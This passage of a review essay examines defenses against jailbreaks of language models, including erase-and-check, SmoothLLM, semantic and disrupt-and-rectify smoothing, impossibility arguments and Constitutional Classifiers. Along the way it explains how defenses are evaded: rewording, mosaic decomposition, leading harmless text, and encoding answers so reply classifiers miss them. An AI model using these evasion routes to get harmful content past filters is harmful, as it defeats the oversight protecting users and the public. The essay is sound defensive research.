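When this happens, the original and attacked copies are identical. Otherwise, in the worst case, the model switches from refusing to complying. The share of refusals can therefore fall by up to 1 − ρ, and the share of compliant answers can rise by the same amount. Refusals are certain to stay in the majority only if their original lead was greater than 2(1 − ρ).

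The paper's proof derives this condition, but its theorem and algorithm require a lead of only 1 − 2ρ. This mistake invalidates the reported radii. The paper recommends keeping 70% of the tokens. For one substitution, ρ is then 0.3, so the correct condition requires a lead greater than 1.4. A lead can't exceed 1, so the method can't certify even one substitution at this setting.

The weaker condition fails for a model that refuses unless the prompt contains one particular trigger word. The model refuses every copy of the original prompt, so its lead is 1, well above the 0.4 that the theorem requires. If the attacker replaces one token with the trigger word, that word appears in 70% of the copies. The model complies with all of those, which changes the vote from refusal to compliance.

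The reported average radius of 14.6 tokens at 70% retention therefore doesn't follow from the proof. It doesn't seem to follow from the weaker condition either, because that would allow at most seven substitutions with the paper's 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence level. With fewer tokens kept, the correct condition could certify one substitution at 30% retention and up to six at 10%, if the model refused nearly every copy. But at 10%, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was only 34.2%.

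The measured results don't depend on the theorem. Cheng and colleagues report that the defense cut the success rate of GCG from 84.2% to 1.2%, and of the rewriting attack TAP from 68.9% to 0.8%. It is less clear how much the defense harms performance for ordinary users, because they give MMLU accuracy at 70% retention as 94.1% in one place and 67.9% in another.

### Erasing tokens and checking what is left

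Suffix attacks leave the original request intact, so a defender who deletes the right tokens can recover it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, built a certificate on this fact. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels any text safe or harmful. To guard against suffixes of up to d tokens, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
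2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains.
3. Keep erasing one more token from the end and checking again, until d tokens are gone.
4. Block the prompt if the filter flagged any of these versions.

If the attacker added 14 tokens to the end of a request and d is 20, one of the versions erase-and-check tests has exactly those 14 tokens erased, leaving the original request. If the filter recognizes that request as harmful, erase-and-check will block the attacked prompt, whatever the 14 tokens are. The defender doesn't need to know where the suffix begins or how the attacker found it.

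The share of attacked prompts that the method blocks is therefore at least the share of plain harmful requests that the filter recognizes. Measuring this requires no attacks at all. With Llama 2 as the filter, the certified detection rate was 92% on 520 AdvBench requests. With DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 requests. (The sample is small, so the true rate for similar requests could still be about 97.5%.)

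When the DistilBERT filter was used without erasing, a version of GCG adapted to attack it reduced its detection rate to zero with only 12 added tokens. Combining the filter with erasing can detect every attacked prompt, because at least one check runs the filter on the unaltered request.

The method can also handle tokens added elsewhere, but then it has to check more versions. The last column below is for the 11-word lock request with 20 added tokens and d = 20.

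| What the attacker may add | What the method erases | Versions to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one block at the end | the last tokens, one at a time | 21 |
| one block anywhere | every block of up to 20 tokens | 431 |
| separate tokens anywhere | every set of up to 20 tokens | about 2.1 billion |

DistilBERT took 0.30 seconds per harmless prompt when the method guarded against one inserted block of up to 30 tokens. When the method guarded against scattered tokens, the time rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens this way and included the case to show that the approach could be extended.

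Each additional check also adds a chance of blocking a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged one version in 1,000 and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block about 2% of harmless prompts and 431 checks 35%. Real errors aren't independent, but Llama 2 did mislabel more harmless prompts as the number of checks grew. For blocks inserted anywhere in the prompt, the researchers tested the method only up to 12 erased tokens, because beyond that both its accuracy and its speed became much worse.

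When it erased 20 tokens from the end, the method passed 98% of harmless prompts with DistilBERT and 97% with Llama 2. DistilBERT did better probably because its training included partly erased harmless prompts labeled "safe". With DistilBERT, the method also passed 98.3% when it erased blocks of up to 30 tokens anywhere in the prompt. The researchers generated these harmless prompts with ChatGPT, so prompts from real users could produce more false alarms.

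The method would raise some false alarms even with a perfect filter. "Explain how to pick the lock on my neighbour's front door, as she has asked me to" may deserve an answer, but erasing the last six words leaves the original request, which the filter flags, so the method blocks the longer one too.

Erase-and-check and the masking certificate protect against different changes. If "paint" replaces "pick" in a prompt, deleting "paint" doesn't restore "pick", so erase-and-check gives no guarantee against substitutions. The masking certificate compares prompts of equal length, so it doesn't cover added tokens.

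Kumar and colleagues also don't certify that harmless prompts stay unblocked under attack, arguing that users have no reason to make their own prompts look harmful. This makes sense for jailbreaks, but a third party who plants text in someone's email might want the recipient's assistant to refuse to read it.

The researchers tested faster variants without a guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the erased versions, so it checks the exact original request only about 30% of the time. It still detected more than 90% of harmful prompts with 20-token suffixes. Removing part of an optimized suffix must therefore often be enough to make the attack fail. SmoothLLM relies on a similar weakness.

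### Voting on altered copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, found that suffixes from GCG are fragile. When they randomly replaced 10% of the characters in a suffix, its success rate on Vicuna and Llama 2 fell below 1%. SmoothLLM turns this into a defense:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
2. Run the chat model on every copy.
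3. Have a judge decide whether each reply is a jailbreak.
4. Take a vote and return one of the replies from the winning side. A tie counts as a successful defense.

The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, since the system doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts.

To calculate the chance that the vote succeeds, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the suffix have changed and works otherwise. Let α be the probability that a random copy has at least k changes in the suffix. Each copy then defuses the attack with probability α, and the defense succeeds if at least half of the copies do:

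chance of success = sum over t from N/2 to N of C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)^(N − t),

with N/2 rounded up if necessary. With 10 copies and α = 0.8, the chance is 99.4%. If ties counted for the attacker, it would be 96.7%.

The value of α is the chance that at least k of the random changes fall in the suffix. If a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and each copy has 24 changed characters, an average of 10 changes per copy fall in the suffix. For k = 6, α is about 97.8%.

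SmoothLLM's formula applies only to k-unstable suffixes, whereas the masking certificate covers every substitution within its radius. An attacker could look for a suffix that still works after a few typos, which SmoothLLM's guarantee might not cover.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on the same two models, using prompts from GCG and the rewriting attack PAIR. Success rates didn't drop to zero at any particular number of changes. Instead, they declined gradually. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with randomly placed character changes, they fitted the curve

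success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

where k is the number of changed characters. This gives about 4.4% after six changes, and the curve never falls below 1.3%.

They therefore replace the strict assumption with one they call (k, ε)-unstable. After at least k changes to the suffix, the attack may still succeed, but with a probability of at most ε. The chance that a copy defuses the attack is then at least

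α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr[at least k changes fall in the suffix].

In their worked example, a company wants the defense to succeed at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. The curve falls below 5% at k = 6, so with the prompt dimensions from the example above, α ≥ 0.95 × 0.978 ≈ 0.93. They suggest using 10 copies, which by the formula gives a success rate above 99.99%. Two copies would give 99.5%, because the attacker would have to succeed on both.

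The position of the changes also matters. When the researchers replaced a continuous block of characters instead of scattered ones, their fitted curve for the attack's success rate leveled off at 4.3%. According to that curve, the rate falls below 5% once 28 characters are changed, but SmoothLLM changes only 24 in this example.

The very high percentages also rely on an assumption that the measurements don't support. The vote formula requires ε to hold for each suffix, but the researchers estimated success rates across many suffixes. Suppose that 95 out of 100 suffixes always fail after six changes and the other five always survive. The average success rate is 5%, as in the example. But more votes don't help against the five robust suffixes, so the defense stops only 95% of the attacks however many copies it makes. An attacker who can test suffixes in advance would use one of those five.

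Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the defense, and they tested only two 7-billion-parameter models. They note that PAIR prompts need a higher k than GCG suffixes for the same ε. This makes sense because a request in ordinary prose usually stays readable with a few typos.

The same kind of character noise can support a certificate that needs no assumption about the suffix. Chen, Wei and colleagues used random character replacements to apply their method to harmful-prompt detectors, again with a threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The average certified radius for GPT-4o was 3.84 characters, shorter than a typical English word.

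## What does such a proof promise against an attacker who can write anything?

The masking certificate covers only prompts close to a harmful request the detector already catches. Let L be the list of harmful requests that researchers tested, r(x) the certified radius of a request x, and d(x, x′) the Hamming distance. The smoothed detector gives each prompt a score g and blocks it if g ≥ τ.

- The proof shows: for every x in L that the detector catches, and for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r(x), g(x′) ≥ τ.
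- A developer wants: for every prompt P that asks for something harmful, g(P) ≥ τ.

In the proof, the researchers choose x and the attacker chooses only x′. In use, the attacker chooses the whole prompt.

Suppose the detector catches "Explain how to pick the lock on my neighbour's front door" with a certified radius of 2. It blocks all of the roughly 1.4 × 10¹¹ versions with one or two changed words, including those nobody has thought of. "Tell me how two bits of wire could open his door" differs from the original in 10 of its 11 words, so the certificate doesn't apply. The detector may still catch this paraphrase, but we would have to test it to find out. If it does, researchers can certify a ball around the paraphrase too, but the attacker can then try a third wording.

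Certifying more requests doesn't solve the problem, because two sensible ways of asking the same question usually differ in more than two words. Almost every new wording would therefore need its own ball of radius 2. Covering all of the roughly 5 × 10⁵¹ sequences of 11 tokens would take more than 10⁴⁰ such balls, though nearly all of those sequences are nonsense and don't need to be covered.

A much simpler program could give the same guarantee for the listed requests by storing them and blocking any prompt that differs from a stored request x in at most r(x) positions. The smoothed detector is more useful because it also catches requests that aren't on the list, but the certificates don't cover those. Researchers can estimate how far the protection extends by certifying a random sample of requests. If 90% of the sample has a radius of at least 2, about 90% of similar requests probably do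 too. But an attacker doesn't pick requests at random and will look for the other 10%.

Erase-and-check has the same gap. Kumar and colleagues certified a 92% detection rate with Llama 2, but this is an average over AdvBench requests, and the filter may miss the other 8% even without a suffix. An attacker can start from a request the filter already misses, or reword another until it gets through.

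### When is a radius too large?

A detector with a certified radius of 2 on the lock request also provably blocks "Explain how to paint the lock on my neighbour's front door", which is one substitution away. This happens because masking sometimes hides the changed word. At β = 0.1, about one copy in ten of the painting request has "paint" masked, and these copies are identical to copies of the original with "pick" masked. If the detector flags one in 2,000 of these copies, the average score reaches 5 × 10⁻⁵, just above the threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

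Chen, Wei and colleagues describe a limit on how large the radius should be. They define K as the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed to make a request harmless. If a request names a harmful action and a target, and both must be removed to make it harmless, K is 2. Some prompt at distance K from the request is harmless, so a perfect judge of meaning would change its answer there. Its answer can stay the same for every prompt only up to a distance of K − 1.

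This limit applies to a real detector only if the detector agrees with the perfect judge on every prompt within the radius. A detector that keeps flagging prompts after they have become harmless can have a larger radius. So a certificate beyond K − 1 is possible, but it proves that the detector blocks some harmless prompts.

The masking proof leads to the same limit for a detector that tracks meaning. Such a detector gives a score of 0 to any copy that hides all K tokens. This happens with probability β^K, so the clean score p is at most 1 − β^K. The proof guarantees a score of p − (1 − β^d) after d substitutions, and therefore

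guaranteed score ≤ β^d − β^K,

which is above zero only if d is less than K.

Chen, Wei and colleagues estimated K for each of their 50 AdvBench prompts. K − 1 averaged 2.12 tokens, and the largest average radius they certified was 2.02 tokens, for GPT-4o. A better proof could hardly extend the average radius on requests this short without also covering harmless prompts.

The estimate of 2.12 may be too generous, because replacing a word can change a request more than removing it. If someone blanks out "pick", a reader can still guess what the lock request is about. Replacing "pick" with "paint" makes the request harmless, and so does changing "neighbour's" to "own". "Tell me how to build a bomb", an example from Robey and colleagues, becomes harmless if the last word is changed to "shed". For requests like these, any radius above zero covers a prompt that deserves an answer. Few people are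 likely to ask about painting a neighbour's lock, but someone locked out of their house might well ask how to pick the lock on their own front door.

For longer prompts, the proof method becomes the main obstacle. When Chen, Wei and colleagues repeated each request five times, the average limit from meaning rose to 14.60 tokens, because an attacker would have to change every repetition to change the request's meaning. With random replacement at β = 0.25, they certified only 6.62 tokens. They calculated that even the best detector that tracks meaning could reach only 7.96 with this noise, which replaces important words as often as unimportant ones. Noise that spares the important words might do better, but they leave open how to compute certificates for it.

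The limit is another reason to doubt the average radius of 14.6 tokens that Cheng and colleagues report. On an 11-token request, a radius that large would cover all 11-token prompts, so the system would have to refuse them all. They state their guarantee around a "benign input", where a large radius would be dangerous. If a system answers the painting question and its decision provably stays the same within one substitution, it also answers the lock-picking question.

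### Infinite suffix radii

Chen, Wei and colleagues get an infinite average radius when the system hides everything after the first 10 tokens, but they warn that this result can be misleading because a few added words can change the right decision.

Suppose a parent writes "Explain how to pick the lock on my neighbour's front door" and adds "is what my son typed. How should I talk to him?" The 11 extra words turn the request into a question about parenting. If the system flags the original request from its first 10 tokens, it provably blocks the parent's question too. An attacker gains nothing by turning a harmful request into a harmless one, so the people blocked this way are ordinary users.

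An attacker can instead put harmless words first. If a prompt begins "Thank you for all your help with my essay yesterday", the detector checks only those 10 words, and the request can follow them. The certificate doesn't cover this prompt, since the detector never catches it. The infinite average doesn't reveal the problem, because one request with an infinite radius makes the average over 50 requests infinite. The share of requests that the system catches, which Kumar and colleagues report for erase-and-check, is more informative.

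### Voting when the attack survives most changes

SmoothLLM's 10-copy vote almost always succeeds if each altered copy has an 80% chance of stopping the attack (α = 0.8). An optimized suffix may be that fragile, but a role-play prompt in ordinary prose usually still makes sense with a few typos. If α is only 0.2, the vote succeeds 3.3% of the time, which is worse than the 20% success rate of a single altered copy.

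| Chance that one copy defuses the attack | Vote of 10 copies succeeds | Vote of 100 copies succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.4 | 36.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 62.3% | 54.0% |
| 0.6 | 83.4% | 98.3% |
| 0.8 | 99.4% | over 99.99% |

(The figures for 0.5 are above 50% because a tie counts as a success for the defender.)

Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so adding copies helps the defender only if α is above one half. Robey and colleagues prove their guarantee for suffixes that stop working once k of their characters are changed. If an attack lies in the meaning of the whole prompt, k may be larger than the number of characters that SmoothLLM changes. If it is, α is zero in their model and the vote never stops the attack.

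In experiments, SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. This result is useful, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Voting over paraphrases

A defender could try to counter an attacker's rewriting by rewriting the prompt too. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) use seven kinds of rewriting instead of random typos: correcting the spelling, changing the tense, swapping in synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting. The model answers several rewritten copies, and a judge decides whether most of the answers are refusals. A small network learns which kind of rewriting to use for each prompt. For example, correcting the spelling changes much of a GCG suffix but little of a fluent PAIR prompt, while summarizing the PAIR prompt may remove some of its story.

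In their own example, though, the summary of a PAIR prompt keeps both the fictional setting and the instruction to begin the reply with "Sure". Faithful rewriting generally has this problem, because if a story gets the model to comply, a good paraphrase of it may too.

Ji and colleagues present their method as an empirical defense, without a certificate. A proof could follow the same lines as the one for masking:

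score of x′ ≥ score of x − δ,

where δ measures how different the rewritten copies of x′ are from those of x. It is 0 if both prompts produce the same rewrites with the same probabilities, and 1 if they have no rewrites in common. For masking, δ is 1 − β^d for any d substitutions. An ideal rewriter would turn every version of the lock question into the same few plain sentences, which would make δ small even for the paraphrase with the wire. The certificate would then cover real rewording.

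But here the rewriter is a language model, and the attacker writes its input. A proof about all paraphrases would have to bound δ for every paraphrase an attacker might submit, including ones designed to confuse the rewriter. Ji and colleagues don't attempt such a bound.

### A guarantee for rewritten prompts?

In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) claim to defend against both token-level and prompt-level attacks and to provide a guarantee. Their system changes random characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy with one of Ji and colleagues' seven kinds of rewriting. It refuses if at least half of the replies are refusals.

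Their theorem states that N copies succeed with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)),

where α is the chance that the model refuses a single altered copy. For a 95% success rate with 10 copies, α must be at least 0.887. The theorem therefore assumes that the model already refuses most altered copies of the attack. If α is 0.2, no number of copies satisfies the condition. The condition is also stricter than necessary, despite the paper's claim that the bound is tight, since the exact vote formula gives 95% at α = 0.70.

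This theorem applies to rewriting only because it doesn't depend on what the prompt looks like. It doesn't give a radius or describe a set of prompts that the system will refuse. Each attack prompt has its own α, which a defender can estimate only by running altered copies of that prompt. A high α for one version of the lock request guarantees nothing about another version.

Lin and colleagues try to go further by linking α to the share q of the prompt that the system changes. They assume that α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq and call L a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can rise, so it gives an upper bound on α(q), not a lower one. The lower bound needs a separate assumption that changing more of the prompt raises α by some minimum amount, and an attacker would look for prompts that violate it.

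The measured results are better than the theory. These are the attack success rates on Vicuna-7B, using the versions of the two rewriting defenses that learn which operation to use. In the adaptive test, PAIR revises its prompts using the defended model's replies.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Adaptive PAIR | Score on ordinary instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | – | 38.1% |
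| perplexity filter | 0% | 96% | 80% | 98% | 37.7% |
| erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 12% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 28% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 22% | 36.7% |

Disrupt-and-Rectify stopped most PAIR prompts with little effect on ordinary users, which is a good result for a defense that needs no access to the model's weights. But 38% of the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks still succeeded. If every prompt had met the theorem's condition for the defense to work 95% of the time, only about 5% would have succeeded, so at least about a third of the prompts must have failed to meet it. PAIR is also a fairly mild adaptive attack compared with the reinforcement learning that Nasr and colleagues used against other defenses.

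Erase-and-check blocked even more PAIR prompts, although its theorem gives no separate guarantee for rewriting. Presumably the filter classified many of the rewritten prompts, or parts of them, as harmful. But the model's score on ordinary instructions fell by about half.

### An audit with publicly shared jailbreaks

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defenses on attacks that they expected to violate the defenses' assumptions. They call a jailbreak semantic if it meets two conditions:

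- It is fluent text with a perplexity in the normal range.
- It contains no short stretch of tokens whose removal would stop the attack.

They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and GitHub, and added some of their own. Many use role-play, invented personas or hypothetical scenarios. They ran the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, without adapting the prompts to the defenses. Before looking at the results, they wrote down how each defense should fail if its assumption were false.

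In one figure, they label PAIR a token-level attack, together with GCG and AutoDAN, which goes against common usage. Ji and colleagues and Lin and colleagues call PAIR prompt-level, and Robey and colleagues call it semantic. PAIR writes fluent prompts, so many of them would probably count as semantic under the audit's own definition. The audit's results therefore apply to publicly shared jailbreaks, not to automated rewriting in general.

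If the added text is at the end, as erase-and-check assumes, erasing more text should expose more harmful requests. Pratap and colleagues erased up to 10%, 30% and 50% of each prompt, or as many as 198 tokens on average, but the attack success rate was 13.16% at all three limits. For each prompt, the erased versions were either all safe or all unsafe.

This is decent evidence that these prompts didn't have a removable attack at the end. It doesn't support the paper's broader claim that no single region contains the attack, because the test deleted text only from the end. Many role-play prompts set the scene first, and deleting the opening might have exposed the request.

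SmoothLLM's typos were expected to leave the prompt's meaning intact, so attack success rates would be no lower than without the defense. On average, they rose slightly, from 13.33% to 15.17%. The next table gives success rates for the single-turn tests. Self-denoised smoothing masks part of the prompt, has the model fill in the gaps, and takes a vote.

| Defense | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Highest rate among the other four models |
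| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 24% | 56% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 4% |
| erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| self-denoised smoothing | 36% | 28% | 0% |
| semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% |
| perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 5% |

No defense protected both Phi-4 and Granite, the two vulnerable models, well. The other four models refused all 100 prompts without any defense, so the averages depend mostly on Phi-4 and Granite.

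Pratap and colleagues conclude that some defenses made models less safe, citing mainly Phi-4 under SmoothLLM. I think the evidence is weak. Erase-and-check and the perplexity filter can only block prompts, so neither should make a model comply more often. Yet DeepSeek-r1's compliance rate rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check, and Gemma 4's rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter. Something else must have differed between the runs, and it could also explain much of Phi-4's 14-point rise. The p-value for that rise is about 0.03, but the audit did not correct for having made 30 such comparisons.

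The sixth defense checks a conversation for signs of an attack after each of its four turns. Its stopping rule is provably good at detecting a change quickly, provided that the suspicion scores start to rise when the attack begins. The scores mostly didn't rise in attacks that split a harmful goal into polite, harmless-looking turns. Of 6,000 conversations, 42.1% ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor flagged only 12.1% of those, compared with 15.1% of the rest. DeepSeek-r1, which had refused all single-turn prompts without a defense, was jailbroken in 75.7% of its conversations. The audit doesn't give a jailbreak rate for these conversations without the monitor, so it is unclear whether the monitor prevented any jailbreaks.

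### What is still useful about the guarantee?

Certificates can rule out some attacks that people use. Anyone can copy a universal suffix from a website and paste it after a request without understanding how it works. If the filter flags the harmful request on its own, erase-and-check also blocks it with any suffix up to the chosen length, including suffixes from search methods not yet invented. The same holds when software adds suffixes to thousands of requests automatically.

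Such a proof is less of an obstacle to an attacker who can reword a request, because rewording often takes fewer queries anyway. Robey and colleagues estimate that a single GCG suffix takes about 256,000 queries with the default settings, while PAIR is advertised as needing about twenty.

A certificate also doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. Chen, Wei and colleagues measured refusal rates of 62% to 88% for randomized defenses under their strongest token search, but a better search could lower those rates. A certified radius of two tokens holds against any search, apart from the small statistical chance that the certificate is wrong. However, it applies only to the detector, threshold and kind of edit that the researchers tested, and they recommend such bounds as a supplement to attack testing and human oversight.

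Small changes are also useful as a minimum test. An attacker who can write anything can also change two words, so a detector that misses harmful two-word variants is unsafe against that attacker. The test should count only variants that still ask for something harmful, or it will penalize a detector for allowing the painting question. Developers could test separately whether the detector allows harmless variants. On the lock request, a good detector would block "pick" and allow "paint", so its certified radius would be zero.

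## What assurance is possible when inputs have no bound?

Ideally, a developer could prove that a system never gives harmful help, whatever anyone writes to it. Two papers from 2023 argue that this standard cannot be met, one for the chat model and the other for filters that inspect its replies. Both arguments rest on assumptions that real systems may not satisfy.

### Behaviors a model rarely shows

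Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two text generators, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before any prompt, the bad one has a weight of α, which safety training can make tiny. A prompt s changes the weights:

odds of the bad component after s = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s),

where P₋(s) and P₊(s) are the probabilities that the bad and good components would write s themselves. The attacker therefore wants text that the bad component would plausibly write and the good one wouldn't. On average, each sentence of such text raises the logarithm of the ratio by at least β, which measures how distinct the two components are.

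Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 5, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. After four typical sentences, the bad component has about a third of the weight. After five, it has almost 99%. The theorem states that a prompt of

(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)/β

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behavior within ε of the bad component's level, or below it. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences at β = 5. Under further assumptions, fixed safety instructions and the model's own earlier refusals make the attack longer but don't prevent it. Picking the best of several replies has the same effect.

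Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B by fine-tuning a copy to behave disagreeably and feeding its text to the ordinary chat version. The chat version began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, and a standard safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

The theorem has stricter conditions than the paper's abstract, which applies the result to any behavior with a nonzero probability. The bad component has to behave badly after every possible prompt and remain distinct from the good one however long the text gets. A model might produce a harmful reply once in a billion times without containing such a component. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, while an attacker may need long, accurate instructions. It leaves open what happens if training removes a behavior completely, if the developer limits the prompt's length, or if something outside the model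 checks the reply.

### Can a filter judge what a reply means?

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters outside the model. Its first argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. So no filter can correctly sort all the code a model might write into harmful and harmless. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also allows a filter that blocks any code it can't classify, but such a filter would block a lot of harmless code.

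Glukhov and colleagues' second argument applies to replies of limited length. A user and a model could share a code in which one sentence stands for another. A filter that receives only "Water the tomatoes on Tuesday" then can't distinguish gardening advice from an encoded answer to a forbidden question. They prove that if the model can apply any reversible code, and the user might know how to reverse it, a filter that screens replies by their decoded meaning has to allow every reply or none.

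This assumption favors the attacker. If a codebook pairs the tomato sentence with a set of forbidden instructions, anyone who has the codebook already has the instructions. A practical code needs a general rule, such as shifting every letter by three places, and the encoded text usually looks odd. The user also normally has to explain the rule to the model, so a filter that reads the prompt and the reply together has more information. The proof doesn't cover such filters, or ones that use the model's internal activations.

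The third argument does apply to filters that read both. It uses decomposition, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. The user splits a forbidden request into harmless questions and asks each one in a separate conversation. Ransomware could be requested this way because it consists largely of functions that ordinary software also needs. In the most extreme version, the filter permits only two replies, and the user has the model spell out a forbidden answer one bit at a time. An answer of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 24,000 questions.

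A mosaic helps only a user who knows which parts to request and how they fit together. The 24,000 questions also have to get past any filter on prompts, and a provider could notice the pattern if they came from one account. For these reasons, Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, by monitoring users and limiting what untrusted text can make a system do.

### Random samples and the worst case

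Rando and colleagues see little hope of building principled defenses while harm and the set of attacks lack formal definitions. They also mention the view that a complex system of defenses might make failures rare enough to be acceptable. To measure how rare failures are, a developer has to choose a distribution of prompts and sample from it.

If a system fails on a share p of this distribution, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

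p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If 300 samples produce no failures, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the average failure rate is below about 1%. The bound falls to 0.1% after 3,000 samples without a failure, and to 0.0003% after a million.

None of these bounds limits the failure rate on the worst prompt, which could be 100%. If 10⁸⁰ of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token suffixes worked every time, a million random suffixes would have about a one in 100 million chance of including any of them. An attacker who finds one by optimization can use it as often as they like.

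The average failure rate also limits how often the model fails against attackers whose prompts resemble the test distribution. If no prompt is more than M times as common among an attacker's prompts as in the test distribution, the model's failure rate on the attacker's prompts is at most M times the average. An average below 0.1% therefore guarantees a rate below 10% for M = 100, but gives no useful limit for M = 1,000 or more. An attacker who keeps sending one prompt that has a one in a billion chance under the test distribution has an M of a billion.

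*BEAVER* (2025) samples prompts at random and calculates definite bounds on the probability that each one produces a forbidden output. It counts a prompt as risky if that probability exceeds a threshold. In a privacy test with 300 prompts, the forbidden output was an address from the leaked Enron data, and the threshold was 10%. For each of five models, at least 42% of the prompt distribution was risky, with 95% confidence. This result shows that the models are unsafe, and it is easier to extend to attackers than a guarantee of safety would be, because anyone can send prompts from that distribution.

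Harmful replies to a single prompt may also be too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a substitute model that gives such replies more often, then reweights the results. Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful reply once in a million times and the substitute gives it once in ten. Each occurrence then counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, which brings the average back to one in a million. A few hundred samples from the substitute are enough to estimate that rate. The paper tests only single-turn prompts on models that don't reason before answering.

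### Conversations and repeated attempts

To extend such an estimate to conversations, researchers also need to model how the user responds to each reply. *Lumos* (2025), a system for writing specifications that researchers can certify, for example, arranges harmful questions in a graph, and each random path through the graph gives a conversation. The model passes only if none of its replies in that conversation is harmful. The resulting statistical guarantee covers only conversations drawn from the graph, and an attacker can ask questions that aren't in it.

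Small risks add up over a conversation, and *TRACE* (2026) bounds the overall risk from above and below. The chance of at least one harmful reply is at most the sum of the chances at each turn, so a risk of 0.1% per turn gives at most 2% over 20 turns. If the risk at each turn is at least 1% given that all earlier replies were safe, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 100 turns is at least 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

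Certified guarantees also weaken as a conversation gets longer. If a method guarantees a 95% chance of safety at each turn, multiplying those probabilities gives only 36% over 20 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on this by grouping similar turns into "modes" and bounding the risk within modes separately from the risk of moving between them. But its bounds for each turn still depend on a budget ε, so they don't cover an attacker who can write anything.

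These calculations also assume that a conversation is harmful only if at least one reply is harmful on its own. According to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), every exchange can pass a check while the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe. The paper proposes scoring the whole session, using signs such as topic drift, accumulating sensitive information and growing compliance. A user could still evade this check by spreading the questions over several accounts.

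Repeated attempts at the same request raise the risk too. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, measured how often an automated attack succeeded at least once, averaged over six models:

| Attempts per request | Measured success | Success if every attempt had an independent 32.69% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32.69% | 32.69% |
| 10 | 59.97% | 98.1% |
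| 100 | 79.49% | over 99.99% |

The last column is far too high because some requests and models are much harder to break than others. An average from single attempts therefore can't predict what a persistent attacker will achieve. The developer has to measure repeated attempts directly, and even then the result applies only to the attack used.

### Checking what leaves the system

A filter on replies can work whatever the attacker's wording, as long as it recognizes the harmful content.

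*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its developers wrote a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden topics, and had language models generate examples of both. They translated and paraphrased these examples, combined them with known jailbreak techniques, and trained two classifiers on the results. The first checks the user's prompt. The second estimates, at every token of the model's reply, whether the full reply will be harmful, so it can stop the model partway through.

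On a sample of prompts from people trying to break the system, about 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with safety training alone. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the reply classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

Later attackers found ways around both classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter a request through harmless material, such as computer code, and have the model reassemble it. Other attacks make the model disguise its answer, for example by replacing chemical names with innocent words. The reply classifier didn't receive the prompt, so it sometimes lacked the information needed to decode those words. This is a practical form of the coding argument from Glukhov and colleagues.

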